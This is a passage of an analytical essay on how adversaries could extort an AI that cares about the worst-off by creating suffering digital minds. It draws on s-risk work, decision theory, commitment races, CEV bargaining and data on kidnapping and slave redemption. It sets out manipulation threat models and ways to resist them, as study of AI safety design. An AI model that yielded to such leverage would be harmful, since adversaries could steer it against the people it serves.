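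*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Incidental s-risks arise when suffering is a by-product of something else. Factory farming causes suffering this way, though Baumann notes that it is currently too small in scale to be an s-risk. Agential s-risks arise when somebody intends the harm, out of sadism, hatred or a wish for revenge. Baumann also puts threats in this category. In an escalating war, for example, one side might threaten worst-case outcomes to force the other to yield. Natural s-risks, such as wild animal suffering on many planets, involve no powerful agent.

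The manufactured stakeholder is an agential risk, even though the adversary wants D's suffering only as a means and would be content if the AI gave in at once. The company with the unhappy workers poses an incidental risk. But Baumann's categories do not exactly match the distinction between threats and trades. A sadist who would torment D anyway, but offers to stop in exchange for something, is proposing a trade, even though the harm is intentional.

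Sotala and Gloor also discuss extortion under the heading of mind crime, Bostrom's term for harm that an AI does to minds inside its own computations. In an example they take from Bostrom, an AI simulates people in enough detail to make them conscious, studies their behavior, and then destroys them. Sotala and Gloor add that an AI might mistreat minds, or threaten to, to blackmail others. For example, a superintelligence in conflict with someone who considers suffering bad might create large numbers of suffering minds to extort that person.

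Sotala and Gloor describe another route to mind crime, in which the first superintelligence gives every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. They think some owners would certainly use theirs for cruelty. This arrangement would also make extortion easier, because every would-be extortionist would have a place to keep victims out of the AI's reach.

Their discussion of safety measures comes closest to the attack on a maximin AI. They suggest giving an AI a simple fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain checks. They warn that if the fallback goal were to reduce suffering and there were several superintelligences, the others could have an incentive to create large amounts of suffering to coerce the one with that goal. Maximin has the same weakness, and a designer might choose either goal for humane reasons.

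Sotala and Gloor report a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to build an AI without a full representation of human values, so that it lacks the information to work out which outcomes are worse than death. This is mainly meant to prevent a small error from turning a benevolent AI into one that seeks such outcomes, but they note that it would also reduce the risk from extortion. But an AI that has to find and help the worst-off could hardly work without that information.

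### When a threat fails

If the AI gives in, the adversary gets its concession and D gets relief. If the AI refuses, the adversary can drop the threat or carry it out, and carrying it out may be the worst outcome. In the example, a maximin AI ranks that outcome below both a concession and a world without the threat. A total utilitarian would agree if there were 20 victims at −10 each, since the total would be −10 if the threat were carried out and 90 after a concession.

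By that stage the adversary may have nothing to gain from hurting D. It might do so anyway to make its next threat believable, or because it had earlier set up a program to punish refusal automatically. It may also have misjudged the AI. An adversary confident that the AI will give in does not expect to have to carry out its threat, so it has little reason to keep the threat small, and a bigger threat may bring a bigger concession. Even rare failures could therefore matter a great deal. If a threat against a trillion minds has a one in a thousand chance of being refused and carried out, the expected number of victims is a billion.

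Threats against a maximin AI can fail even though it concedes readily. It will refuse if it thinks that D is probably fake, and if it is wrong, D suffers. Threats will also fail when rival adversaries make incompatible demands.

These outcomes also affect how maximin applies as a rule for decisions under uncertainty, the version that Harsanyi attacked. Bostrom rejected that rule too, because if extinction is the worst case, it implies that everyone should party as if there were no tomorrow. Sotala and Gloor reply that some outcomes are worse than extinction, so the rule would favour actions that avoid the worst suffering. Someone who followed it would have a strong reason to prevent a threat from being carried out, which could mean giving in or making threats less likely.

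### Why caring about suffering makes an agent a target

The thought experiments suggest a general argument, which has nothing specifically to do with maximin:

1. An agent cares enough about suffering to give something up to prevent it.
2. Other parties know this.
3. They can cause suffering for less than the concession is worth to them.
4. The agent cannot stop them by force.
5. The agent gives in often enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

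It follows that other parties have a reason to threaten suffering which they would not have had if the agent had been indifferent. The third and fifth premises depend on each other. Let $V$ be what the concession is worth to the adversary, $c$ the cost of making the threat, $e$ the extra cost of carrying it out, and $p$ the probability that the agent gives in. If the adversary always carries out a threat that fails, threatening pays when

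$$pV > c + (1-p)\,e$$

Suppose the adversary gains 100 from the concession and loses 1 by making the threat. If it loses another 20 by carrying out a failed threat, it needs a success rate above 17.5% to gain on average. If it loses only another 1, a rate of about 2% is enough.

One objection is that such threats hardly ever occur. Farms show that it is easy to make vast numbers of animals suffer, and many vegans care deeply about animals, yet people hardly ever threaten to torture animals unless vegans pay them. At least one person appears to have tried something like it, possibly as a joke. The threats may be rare partly because vegans would refuse, knowing that payment would invite more demands. Vegans are also scattered and have little to hand over as a group, so $V$ is small. An AI that controlled a large share of the world's resources would be a single target with a great deal to give.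 If concern for digital minds spread mainly within one country or company, its rivals might also find the threat useful.

In a closer parallel from politics, a party that wants lower carbon emissions may face opponents who propose policies that would raise emissions, just so they can drop the proposals in exchange for something else. The tactic appeals to these opponents partly because they don't expect to have to carry out the policies.

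The cost of execution, $e$, is a second reason for doubt. A digital hostage is easier to hold than a kidnapped person, but the adversary still has to pay for computing and may face retaliation. Some readers of the story about the spheres thought the right response was war, partly to protect whoever the aliens would have threatened next. If the AI can find and punish its adversary, $e$ may be high even when running D costs almost nothing.

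Some people also find the fifth premise implausible because they think an agent so easily manipulated would never become powerful enough to be worth extorting. That may be true of people and states that have to compete for power. But an AI could get its power from designers who tested it on everything except extortion, and an agent can be very capable in one respect and foolish in another.

A more fundamental objection is that an adversary can threaten anything anyone values, such as China for someone who cares about China. Caring about nothing would remove this problem, but nobody concludes that it is better to care about nothing. The objection is true, but values differ in how much an adversary must do to attack them. If someone could not bear the existence of heaps with a non-prime number of pebbles, aliens could extort that person by piling up pebbles on their own planet and sending photographs.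 An aversion to suffering anywhere is exposed in the same way, as the table shows.

| What the agent cares about | What the adversary must do | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of paperclips | Destroy the agent's paperclips or stop it making more | How many there are or could be |
| Welfare of people now alive | Reach those people and hurt them | How many there are, and how badly they can suffer |
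| Total suffering anywhere | Run suffering minds on its own computers | The adversary's computing power |
| Lowest welfare of any individual | Run one mind that is worse off than everybody else | The lowest possible level of welfare, if there is one |

The argument shows that caring about suffering has a drawback when other parties are ruthless, but not that caring is a mistake. The argument needs all five premises, and an agent could keep the first while trying to make the fifth false by refusing to give in to threats, if refusal does discourage them.

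### What maximin adds

An AI that tries only to minimise total suffering, measured by adding up how far below zero each individual falls, behaves like a maximin AI in the basic example. Refusing leaves D with 10 points of suffering, while conceding leaves nobody below zero, so the AI concedes however much A, B and C lose on the way down to zero. The two objectives lead to different choices when the adversary changes the terms.

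| Adversary's terms | Suffering minimiser | Maximin AI |
|---|---|---|
| D rises from −10 to 0; A, B and C fall to 40, 30 and 20 | Concedes | Concedes |
| D rises from −10 to 0; A, B and C fall to −9 each | Refuses | Concedes |
| D rises from 10 to 25; A, B and C fall to 40, 30 and 20 | Has no reason to concede | Concedes |
| 1,000 victims rise from −10 to 0; A, B and C fall to −11 each | Concedes | Refuses |

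In the second row, conceding would create 27 points of suffering to prevent 10, so the suffering minimiser refuses, while the maximin AI accepts. The amount of suffering a concession prevents does not limit what an adversary can extract from a maximin AI. In the third row, nobody suffers at any point, so an AI that cared only about suffering would gain nothing by conceding, but a maximin AI still concedes.

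Maximin does better in the last row, because a thousand victims give the adversary no more leverage than one. The adversary can still get its way by lowering a single victim to −12. A suffering minimiser gives an adversary a reason to create enormous numbers of victims, which is how a threat becomes an s-risk, whereas a maximin AI gives it a reason to make one victim as miserable as possible.

That does not make maximin the safer objective, because far more adversaries could create one victim than could create a trillion, and each would have to make its victim worse off than the others' victims. If attacks on a maximin AI produced suffering on an astronomical scale, the cause would probably be that a great many people had tried it, or that one digital victim had been run at very high speed for a very long time.

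### Bargaining power for people who want others hurt

An AI can give power to people who threaten harm even if its designers never told it to put the worst-off first. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal for what an extremely advanced AI should do if its builders could align it with a very complicated goal. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it could, and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that they would then agree.

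People might still disagree, so one version of CEV borrows a procedure that Bostrom suggested for someone torn between moral theories. Each person has a delegate in an imaginary parliament. The delegates negotiate as if a lottery would settle the vote, giving each some chance of dictating the outcome. This protects minorities who feel strongly. A few people horrified by cruelty to animals can outweigh a large majority with only a slight interest in it, because the majority's delegates would rather give way on it than risk losing something they care about more.

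Thomas Cederborg objected that the same feature rewards people who want others to suffer. Suppose 1% of the population sincerely wants to create Hell for everybody else. Count Heaven as worth 1 to each of the others, count an outcome that gives them nothing as 0, and let Hell be worth $-h$. If the remaining 99% all want the same Heaven, the lottery is worth

$$0.99 - 0.01h$$

to each of them. Their delegates should accept any settlement that is worth more than this.

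| How bad Hell is, compared with how good Heaven is | Value of the lottery to the 99% |
|---|---|
| 0 (the 1% would only take everything for themselves) | 0.99 |
| 10 times | 0.89 |
| 50 times | 0.49 |
| 100 times | −0.01 |
| 1,000 times | −9.01 |

If the punishment is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, the 99% would do better to give up the entire future than to face the lottery. If it is 1,000 times as bad, they would accept a guaranteed punishment nine times as bad as Heaven is good to avoid the lottery. The 1% would not have this power if they were merely greedy. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* concludes more generally that the more harm someone wants the AI to inflict, the more influence they gain over it.

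Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on the Arbital page. He gave the example of a 1% minority and a Hell 100 times as bad, and agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start negotiations from such a lottery. He added that anyone who could not reliably see the problem would not be fit to implement CEV. He had never meant CEV for a first attempt at advanced AI.

Some people have answered that the example depends on unlimited disutility, and that a sensible measure of human preferences would limit how bad any outcome can be. A limit helps, but even if Hell could be only ten times as bad as Heaven is good, the 1% could still extract about a tenth of the future's value. The limit would have to be low, yet a powerful AI could presumably devise something much worse than people can imagine. Others hope that nobody would still want to hurt people after learning all the facts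 and thinking them through. That would have to be true of nearly everyone who wants to now, because a small remaining group would be enough to make the threat.

Changing the procedure creates other problems. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers letting delegates vote only for options that leave nobody worse off. It argues that, among billions of people, anything the AI did, even nothing, would make somebody worse off, so the delegates would have no options left. Removing the lottery would stop a tiny minority from dominating, but a united majority of 51% could then do whatever it liked to the other 49%, even if its members barely cared about the result. The essay traces both problems to the idea of an AI that does what a group wants, which leaves each individual without meaningful influence over what the AI wants for them. One remedy would be for the AI to ignore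 any preference about a person unless that preference expresses concern for the person's well-being or the person approves of it.

The people in Cederborg's example want Hell for its own sake and would vote for it if no deal were possible, so their offer to settle for less is a trade rather than a threat in the sense that applies to the noisy neighbour. An AI that refused only threats would still deal with them. Their power comes from the lottery, which gives them a chance to inflict harm they could never have inflicted by themselves.

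A maximin AI holds no lottery and would not create Hell to please a minority, because that would lower the minimum. But a person with the same hatred could still steer it. Suppose Bill is so tormented by other people's happiness that his welfare is −10 when A, B and C have 80, 60 and 50, but rises to 0 if they fall to 40, 30 and 20. These are the same numbers as in D's case. The AI will lower the others' welfare to raise Bill's, even if he never asks it to. Ignoring his preferences about A, B and C would not prevent this, because his misery is part of his own welfare.

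## Refusing to reward threats

Bill would be miserable whatever policy the AI followed, but D exists only because the adversary expects to gain from creating it. The case for refusing threats is that if the adversary knew the AI would never concede, it would have no reason to create D, and A, B and C would stay at 80, 60 and 50. Refusal is a demanding policy for a maximin AI, which must be ready to leave the worst-off individual in torment when deterrence fails.

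### How rarely the AI would have to give in

Threats pay when $pV > c + (1-p)e$, so an adversary who gains $V$ from a concession, spends $c$ on the victim and loses a further $e$ by carrying out the threat needs a success rate, $p$, of more than

$$\frac{c+e}{V+e}$$

Suppose the concession is worth 100. A kidnapper spends 20 on seizing a hostage and would lose another 40 by killing them, mostly because the police would search harder. Kidnapping is then profitable only if more than 43% of demands succeed. An adversary who spends 0.1 on building D and another 0.1 on running it after a refusal needs a success rate of only 0.2%. An AI that gave in to 1% of demands would deter the kidnapper but not the adversary.

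Designers could also change the other terms. If they limited what the AI could give away, so that $V$ fell from 100 to 1, the adversary would have to succeed 18% of the time. But this limit may also restrict what the AI can give to people in need. Punishing the adversary doesn't have this drawback. If punishment raised $e$ from 0.1 to 1 while $V$ stayed at 100, the adversary would have to succeed about 1.1% of the time, so an AI that gave in once in a hundred times would be safe. Punishment only works if the AI, or somebody else, can find the adversary.

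### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

In the worked example, the AI concedes because it considers only what will happen from now on. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) calls such agents "consequentialists". They choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care whether their options result from someone's past malicious behaviour. Such an AI would treat a suffering mind the same way whether an adversary built it for leverage or it came to suffer by accident.

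The alternative is to choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) recommends finding the best policy and then following it, whatever the agent goes on to observe. One of its examples is a blackmailer who can predict what the agent will do and sends demands only to agents that would pay. Refusing is therefore the better policy, even though paying looks like the better act once a demand has arrived. Theories that select policies this way are "updateless", because the agent chooses its policy before updating its beliefs on what it observes. This is one of two ideas behind the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

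Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would cause. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes a rival theory and tests it on an agent called Fiona. A blackmailer can do Fiona $1 million of damage and demands $1,000 not to do it, but sends the demand only after predicting that she will pay. Under causal decision theory, Fiona pays when the letter comes, because nothing she does now can change the prediction and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. Under functional decision theory, she considers what would happen if her way of deciding led her to refuse. The blackmailer would have predicted the refusal and sent no letter, so she refuses.

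The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens a refuser 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs Fiona $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs her $1,000 every time, so she should still refuse. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and she should pay. *Functional Decision Theory* predicts that some readers will still resist this advice, because Fiona has to refuse after she has already received the letter.

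An agent that follows causal decision theory can also escape blackmail by binding itself to refuse threats before any adversary has studied it. Causal decision theory recommends this because it would cause adversaries to leave the agent alone. Designers could do the same by building the rule into the agent. The two theories disagree about what to do when an adversary made its prediction before the agent could bind itself.

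All of this depends on how much a willingness to surrender raises the chance of receiving an ultimatum. In the story of the black spheres, the general's refusal looks like common sense because people who refuse blackmail usually attract less of it. But it is unclear from the story whether the aliens considered humanity's attitude. Refusing achieved nothing if they would have tortured the copies whatever they expected humanity to do. But if they chose humanity because they expected it to surrender, a reputation for refusing would have protected both the copies and the citizens.

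### Whether maximin supports refusal

Let $t_R$ be the chance that somebody threatens an AI with a policy of refusing, and $t_C$ the chance for one with a policy of conceding. Suppose that the AI will face one threat at most, and that adversaries always carry out threats that fail. The minimum is 50 if no threat comes, −10 if the AI refuses one, and 0 if it concedes. The expected minimums are

$$\text{refuse: } 50(1-t_R) - 10\,t_R = 50 - 60\,t_R, \qquad \text{concede: } 50(1-t_C) + 0\,t_C = 50 - 50\,t_C$$

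Refusing is better when $t_R$, the chance that a refusing AI is threatened, is less than five-sixths of $t_C$, the chance that a conceding AI is threatened. For example, if a conceding AI has a 60% chance of being threatened, its expected minimum is 20. A refusing AI's expected minimum is 32 if refusal cuts that chance to 30%, but only 17 if refusal cuts it to 55%.

The requirement becomes stricter as threats get worse, though preventing a sixth of all threats seems modest. If D would be at $-L$ after a refusal, the fraction is $50/(50+L)$.

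| D's level if the AI refuses | Refusal is better if threats against a refusing AI are less than |
|---|---|
| −10 | 5/6 as frequent as against a conceding AI |
| −50 | 1/2 as frequent |
| −100 | 1/3 as frequent |
| −1,000 | 1/21 as frequent |

An AI that refuses to give in to threats needs adversaries to know its policy, because otherwise they still have a reason to make the worst threats. If they misjudge the policy and threaten an outcome valued at −1,000, refusing is worth it only if it prevents more than 20 of every 21 such threats.

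The fraction also depends on how the AI compares a world of three people with a world of four. The calculation so far ignores how many people exist, as Bossert's maximin does. Critical-level leximin with a critical level of 20 treats a world without D as if it had a fourth person at 20, so avoiding the threat is worth less. Comparing expected minimums then favours refusal only if refusing makes threats less than two-thirds as frequent.

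Having many potential adversaries makes deterrence harder, because a single failure sets the minimum. Suppose 1,000 adversaries act independently, and each has a 10% chance of threatening an AI that concedes. At least one threat is then practically certain, and the expected minimum is 0, assuming the AI can meet every demand without anyone falling below 0. If refusal cuts each adversary's chance to 0.1%, there is still a 63% chance of at least one threat, and the expected minimum is about 12. At 0.2%, the chance of at least one threat is 86%, and the expected minimum is about −2. Refusal would then be worse than conceding by this measure, even though it prevented 98% of threats.

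That example is generous to conceding, because it assumes the AI can give in about a hundred times and still keep everyone at 0 or above. If the demands together pushed A, B and C down to −9, conceding would be barely better than refusing once the threats had been made, and nearly any deterrence would make refusal the better policy. The more adversaries would take, the less deterrence is needed for a maximin AI to prefer a policy of refusal.

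An AI that judged each policy by its worst possible result would instead concede. The worst result of refusing is −10, because somebody might make the threat anyway, while the worst result of conceding is 0. The AI would concede even if refusing prevented all but one threat in a billion. It would refuse only if it were certain that nobody would threaten an AI that refuses.

The same happens if the AI averages each individual's welfare over all possible situations before taking the minimum. If not existing counts as zero, D's expected welfare is $-10\,t_R$ under refusal and 0 under concession. Everyone else's is above zero either way, so the AI concedes unless $t_R$ is zero. A designer who wants a maximin AI to refuse threats must therefore have it choose policies rather than acts and average the minimum welfare in each situation. A total utilitarian AI needs neither instruction in this example,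 because even after D exists, refusing gives a total of 180 and conceding gives 90.

Choosing the better policy does not help D if the adversary was undeterred and has already created D. The AI could still try to rescue D, which would not reward the adversary. Suppose it could seize the machine that holds D by using resources that would leave A, B and C at 40, 30 and 20, the same figures as for a concession. An AI willing to give up that much in ransom should be willing to give up as much for a rescue. Even a rescue that works half the time would raise the expected minimum after a refusal from −10 to −5, and refusal would then need to prevent only one threat in eleven.

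### Adversaries whom refusal does not deter

*To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) uses a simple game to analyze when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating with terrorists. According to *Terrorism and game theory* (2003), the success of such a pledge in that analysis depends on four assumptions: terrorists believe it, nobody lacks relevant information, terrorists gain only if negotiations succeed, and the government spends enough on security to stop them from taking hostages at all. The 2003 paper describes all four as doubtful in practice.

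An AI might do better than a government on the first. A new president can abandon a predecessor's pledge, and the same president may weaken when a hostage appears on television. *Terrorism and game theory* concludes that only a restraint such as a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment would stop a government from breaking its word. Developers could let outsiders inspect an AI's program and test it with simulated threats. But they could also change the program later, and an adversary might hope that seeing D would persuade them to.

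A harder problem is that an adversary may not know the AI will refuse. Fiona's blackmailer studies her before deciding whether to write, but a real adversary may be unable to examine the AI, or may examine it and draw the wrong conclusion. Someone who assumes that any AI built to help the worst-off must give in will create D even if this AI would refuse. If the threat needs only a 0.2% chance of success to be worth making, even an adversary who is 99% sure that the AI will refuse has reason to try.

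Some adversaries would also gain from D's suffering itself. Anyone who enjoys cruelty has a lower $e$, which can be negative. With $V$ at 100, $c$ at 0.5 and $e$ at −0.4, a threat is worth making once its chance of success exceeds about 0.1%. If $e$ were −1, the adversary would create D even with no hope of a concession, and refusing would only remove its reason to stop. A policy that refuses all threats but accepts trades would make a deal with this adversary, since the torment would happen anyway, but that would give everyone else a reason to pretend to be a sadist.

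Refusing threats does not protect against the saboteur or the company with unhappy workers, and an extortionist could also avoid making a demand by building the concession into D's needs. Suppose the extortionist wants the AI to close a rival's laboratory, and creates D to feel unbearable distress for as long as the laboratory stays open. The AI then faces a miserable mind and an obvious way to help it, though nobody has asked for anything. To refuse, the AI would have to consider why D was designed that way.

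### Racing to commit first

If the AI refused only the adversaries it could deter and conceded to the rest, adversaries would have a reason to make themselves impossible to deter. One could write a program that creates D on a fixed date and torments it until the AI concedes, then give up any means of stopping the program. By the time the AI considered its reply, the adversary would have no decision left to influence. Giving in to such programs would lead to more of them, so the AI has to refuse these too, and adversaries have to know that it will before they write them.

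Each side therefore wants to commit before the other. Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that consequentialists can end up racing to commit as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. A side that commits early does so before it has learned much about its opponent. If the AI has bound itself to refuse and the adversary has bound itself to punish refusal, neither can back down, and D suffers. Each might have chosen differently if it had known about the other's commitment in time.

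Updateless reasoning does not remove this problem. An updateless AI follows the policy that looked best given its initial beliefs. If it initially believed that nearly all adversaries respond to deterrence, it might keep refusing even as evidence accumulated that they do not. An adversary that reasons the same way, starting from the belief that nearly all AIs will give in, would keep making threats.

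The question is unsettled. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally proposed a solution that relied on the idea that an agent can resist another's influence by committing itself before simulating the other. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal might prevent a disaster if both sides race and their commitments conflict slightly. That claim doesn't cover a case where one side demands everything and the other refuses to give anything.

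### Mistaking need for extortion

A maximin AI that refuses too readily will fail the individuals it exists to serve. Suppose that honest claims come from minds as badly off as D, that relieving them would cost A, B and C as much as a concession, and that the AI cannot tell these claims from threats. Let $h$ be the chance of an honest claim, which does not depend on the AI's policy, and suppose again that only one claim of either kind can arise. Even if refusing all claims prevented every threat, it would raise the expected minimum only when

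$$60h < 50h + 50\,t_C, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad h < 5\,t_C$$

If an AI that concedes to threats had a 5% chance of receiving one, refusing everyone would be a mistake whenever the chance of an honest claim was above 25%. Refusing an honest claimant deters nobody, so the claimant bears the whole loss.

The AI could investigate each claim instead of refusing them all, but it could err in either direction. A strict test rejects people in real need who cannot document how they came to suffer, and a digital mind in distress may not know who created it or why. Loosening the test lets adversaries through, and those who know how it works will prepare for it.

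### What ransom policies have done to kidnapping

Governments have tried refusing for decades, so there is some evidence on whether it works. Since 1973, the United States has declined to make concessions to terrorists holding hostages, and Britain has a similar policy. In 2012 an American Treasury official claimed that kidnappers seeking ransoms had come to prefer victims of other nationalities. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested whether the data supported this kind of claim.

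They compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten countries with a reputation for paying, including France, Germany and Italy. Their statistical model treats kidnappings as random events whose average rate can shift on dates estimated from the data. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a review for the RAND Corporation, gives the share of cases in which the kidnappers of each group's citizens obtained concessions.

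| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries with a reputation for paying | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues estimate that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978. These figures suggest that without such successes there would have been between 53% and 79% as many kidnappings. If adversaries responded to an AI's policy as kidnappers seem to respond to concessions, a maximin AI facing a single possible threat of −10 should refuse, because that requires only a cut to below five-sixths. If the threat were −100, it should concede, because refusing would require a cut to a third.

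This is only a rough guide, because neither side was consistent. In the table, concessions were made for the supposed refusers' citizens in about a tenth of cases, and the reputed payers conceded in fewer than a quarter. The study therefore cannot show what happens when a target nearly always refuses, which must be true for D to have little downside.

Other researchers found no deterrent effect. Jenkins cites a 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, which found little sign that jihadist groups selected victims by nationality. They seemed to take whoever they could reach. A 2017 study for the think tank New America covered 1,185 Western hostages taken by terrorists, militants and pirates between 2001 and 2016. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped.

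Raw totals do not show whether refusing concessions deters kidnappers. A database that Jenkins uses records the kidnappings of 356 Americans, 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans between 1970 and 2016. The United States and Britain have the firmest policies and the highest totals, but more of their citizens may be in dangerous places, and they may be more attractive as political targets. American cases average only eight a year, so any effect of policy is hard to detect.

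Jenkins says refusal might not deter kidnappers because they may not know about the policy, may not believe it, or may not care. Eighteen of the 356 American cases involved remote tribal groups or lone individuals, some of them mentally disturbed, who are unlikely to have understood the policy. Others had reason to doubt it, because the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to get hostages out of Lebanon. Unknown perpetrators carried out another 118 kidnappings. Most seem to have been criminal gangs that wanted cash and had no reason to care whether it came from a government or a family. Political groups may also want publicity, which they get even if nobody pays.

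Jenkins finds stronger evidence that paying ransoms encourages kidnappers than that refusing to pay discourages them. In 1969, urban guerrillas in Brazil kidnapped the American ambassador and demanded the release of 15 prisoners. The government agreed. Other kidnappings followed, and the government eventually released 70 prisoners in exchange for the Swiss ambassador, whom guerrillas had seized in December 1970. In Argentina, where the government refused to negotiate but companies paid, guerrillas turned to company executives, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Similarly, if a maximin AI refused every demand, adversaries might turn to its developers, or to anyone else who pitied D and had something to give.

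Kidnapping declined most clearly where the authorities caught kidnappers or destroyed their organisations. In the United States, victims' families routinely pay ransoms, but kidnapping for ransom is uncommon because kidnappers are likely to go to prison. In the payoff condition, a high $c$ and $e$ can deter even when $p$ is high. An adversary who can run D from a hidden computer has much less to fear from the authorities.

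Refusing to pay ransoms puts hostages at greater risk. Jihadist groups killed 47% of the Americans they held, 32% of the Britons and 12% of other Western hostages, according to Loertscher and Milton. New America found that eight in ten hostages from the European Union came home from jihadist captivity, compared with one in three from Britain and one in four from the United States. Hostility to the two countries probably explains part of the gap, though France has a similar reputation among jihadists and a much higher release rate. According to Detotto (2015), in *Ransom Kidnapping*, limiting families' ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent but can affect how long victims remain captive and whether they survive.

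The analogy with D is imperfect. Kidnappers often do not know beforehand whom they will catch, whereas an adversary designs D for one particular AI and can study its policy first. An adversary who wants only a concession also lacks a terrorist's interest in publicity. Both differences suggest that refusal would deter threats against an AI more effectively than it deters kidnapping. But kidnapping takes nerve, planning and physical access to a victim, so few people are willing to attempt it, while far more could rent a computer.

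### Buying people out of slavery

D resembles a captive in a slave market more than a hostage, because an adversary must create a victim before it can sell the victim's relief. In the 1990s, charities bought slaves in Sudan to free them, and critics argued that the money encouraged slave raids. Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger analysed the question in *Some Simple Analytics of Slave Redemption*. According to the summary of their model in *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves* (Rogers and Swinnerton, 2004), the redeemers' demand raises the price of slaves. Slaveholders then buy fewer people but raiders capture more, so more people are enslaved at some point, although fewer remain in slavery.

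Macmillan's *Slave Redemption When the Supply Curve Is Not Perfectly Inelastic*, from an economics textbook, gives a hypothetical example in which redeemers push the price of a slave from $15 to $30. Slaveholders then buy 600 people instead of 1,000, and traffickers supply 2,200 instead of 1,000. The redeemers free 1,600 people, but 1,200 of them would never have been enslaved without the extra demand, so the net gain is 400.

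The result depends on how easily traffickers can find more victims. If they could find none, each person the redeemers bought would mean one fewer person in slavery. If traffickers could supply any number of people at $15 each, the price would not rise, slaveholders would still buy 1,000 people, and all 1,600 people the redeemers freed would have been captured to be sold to them. Digital minds are close to the second case because the cost per copy of a program barely rises with the number of copies.

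D's case is even worse than slave redemption, because only the AI would give the adversary anything for D. Redeemers compete with slaveholders for people whom raiders would have captured anyway, but every D exists because the AI might give in. The market in unhappy digital workers is more like the slave market, since the company has a use for the workers and the AI would be buying out minds that already existed. Even there, the company could replace each freed worker with a copy.

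Redeemers in Sudan defended themselves by pointing out that the price of a slave had stayed at around $50. Rogers and Swinnerton show that this proves little. In their model, raiders and buyers take time to find each other. Let $p^*$ be the price, $B$ the number of ordinary buyers, $R$ the number of redeemers, $S$ the number of raiders with a captive to sell, and $C(S)$ the cost of a capture. Raiding expands until

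$$p^{*}\,F\!\left(\frac{B+R}{S}\right) = C(S)$$

where $F$ reduces the value of a sale according to how long the raider expects to wait for it. A raider with a one in twelve chance of finding a buyer each month expects to wait a year. If redeemers doubled that chance, the expected wait would fall to six months. The money would then be worth more to the raider at the time of capture, so raiding would increase even though the price had not changed.

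Rogers and Swinnerton conclude that redemption still frees more people than it causes raiders to capture. One reason is that each further capture costs more than the last, which limits how far raiding can grow. Copying digital minds removes that limit. If $C(S)$ is the same however many victims there are, the equation holds only when $S$ grows in proportion to $B+R$. Ordinary buyers then get as many victims as they would without redemption, and redemption frees only victims who were created because of it. A maximin AI therefore could not infer from a low, steady ransom that paying it did no harm.

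Nobody has measured how redemption affected slave raids in Sudan. One charity said that raids had declined while it was buying more people, but other efforts to stop the raids were under way at the same time. Because evidence was lacking, Rogers and Swinnerton gave great weight to the harm people suffer when they are captured. Raiders in Sudan often killed the men of a village, burned the houses, and beat or raped the women and children they took, and freeing a captive later undoes none of this. Rogers and Swinnerton therefore advised extreme caution about redemption in Sudan, and less caution where traffickers trick their victims and the worst treatment starts only after the sale. D's case is more like Sudan, because an adversary has to make D suffer before it can offer to stop the suffering.

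## Excluding or discounting minds created for leverage

An adversary can use D's suffering to extract concessions only because D's welfare counts in the AI's objective. Designers could change the objective so that D counts for less, or not at all, instead of teaching the AI to refuse. In the running example, A, B, C and D have welfare levels of 80, 60, 50 and −10 if the AI refuses, and 40, 30, 20 and 0 if it concedes. Any change that protects A, B and C also has to handle harder cases: a child born after the change takes effect, a copy of someone the AI already protects, a protected person whom an adversary makes miserable, and an innocent group that an adversary wants the AI to disregard.

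### Closing the list at a fixed date

Under the simplest rule, the AI counts only people who are alive on the day it starts work, so it ignores D and refuses. A contributor to an online discussion about AI and morality defended this kind of rule because an AI can reliably identify only people who already exist, and its builders need the support only of people alive at the time. The contributor thought later generations had nothing to fear if existing people wanted them treated well, because the AI would serve that wish along with the others.

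Under maximin, that protection is patchy, because a child born after the list closes gets help only if someone on the list would be badly off without it. Suppose A has a daughter after the list closes. She falls ill, which lowers A from 80 to 70, and treating her would lower C from 50 to 49. The AI lets her stay ill, because treating her would lower the minimum and A's grief doesn't. If she were C's daughter and her illness lowered C to 40, the AI would treat her.

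An adversary can use the same sympathy to bring D back into the calculation. If knowing that D is suffering lowers C's welfare to −10 until the suffering stops, the AI will concede, because conceding leaves C at 20. Designers could tell the AI to ignore C's feelings about minds that are not on the list, but then it would also ignore C's feelings about a sick daughter.

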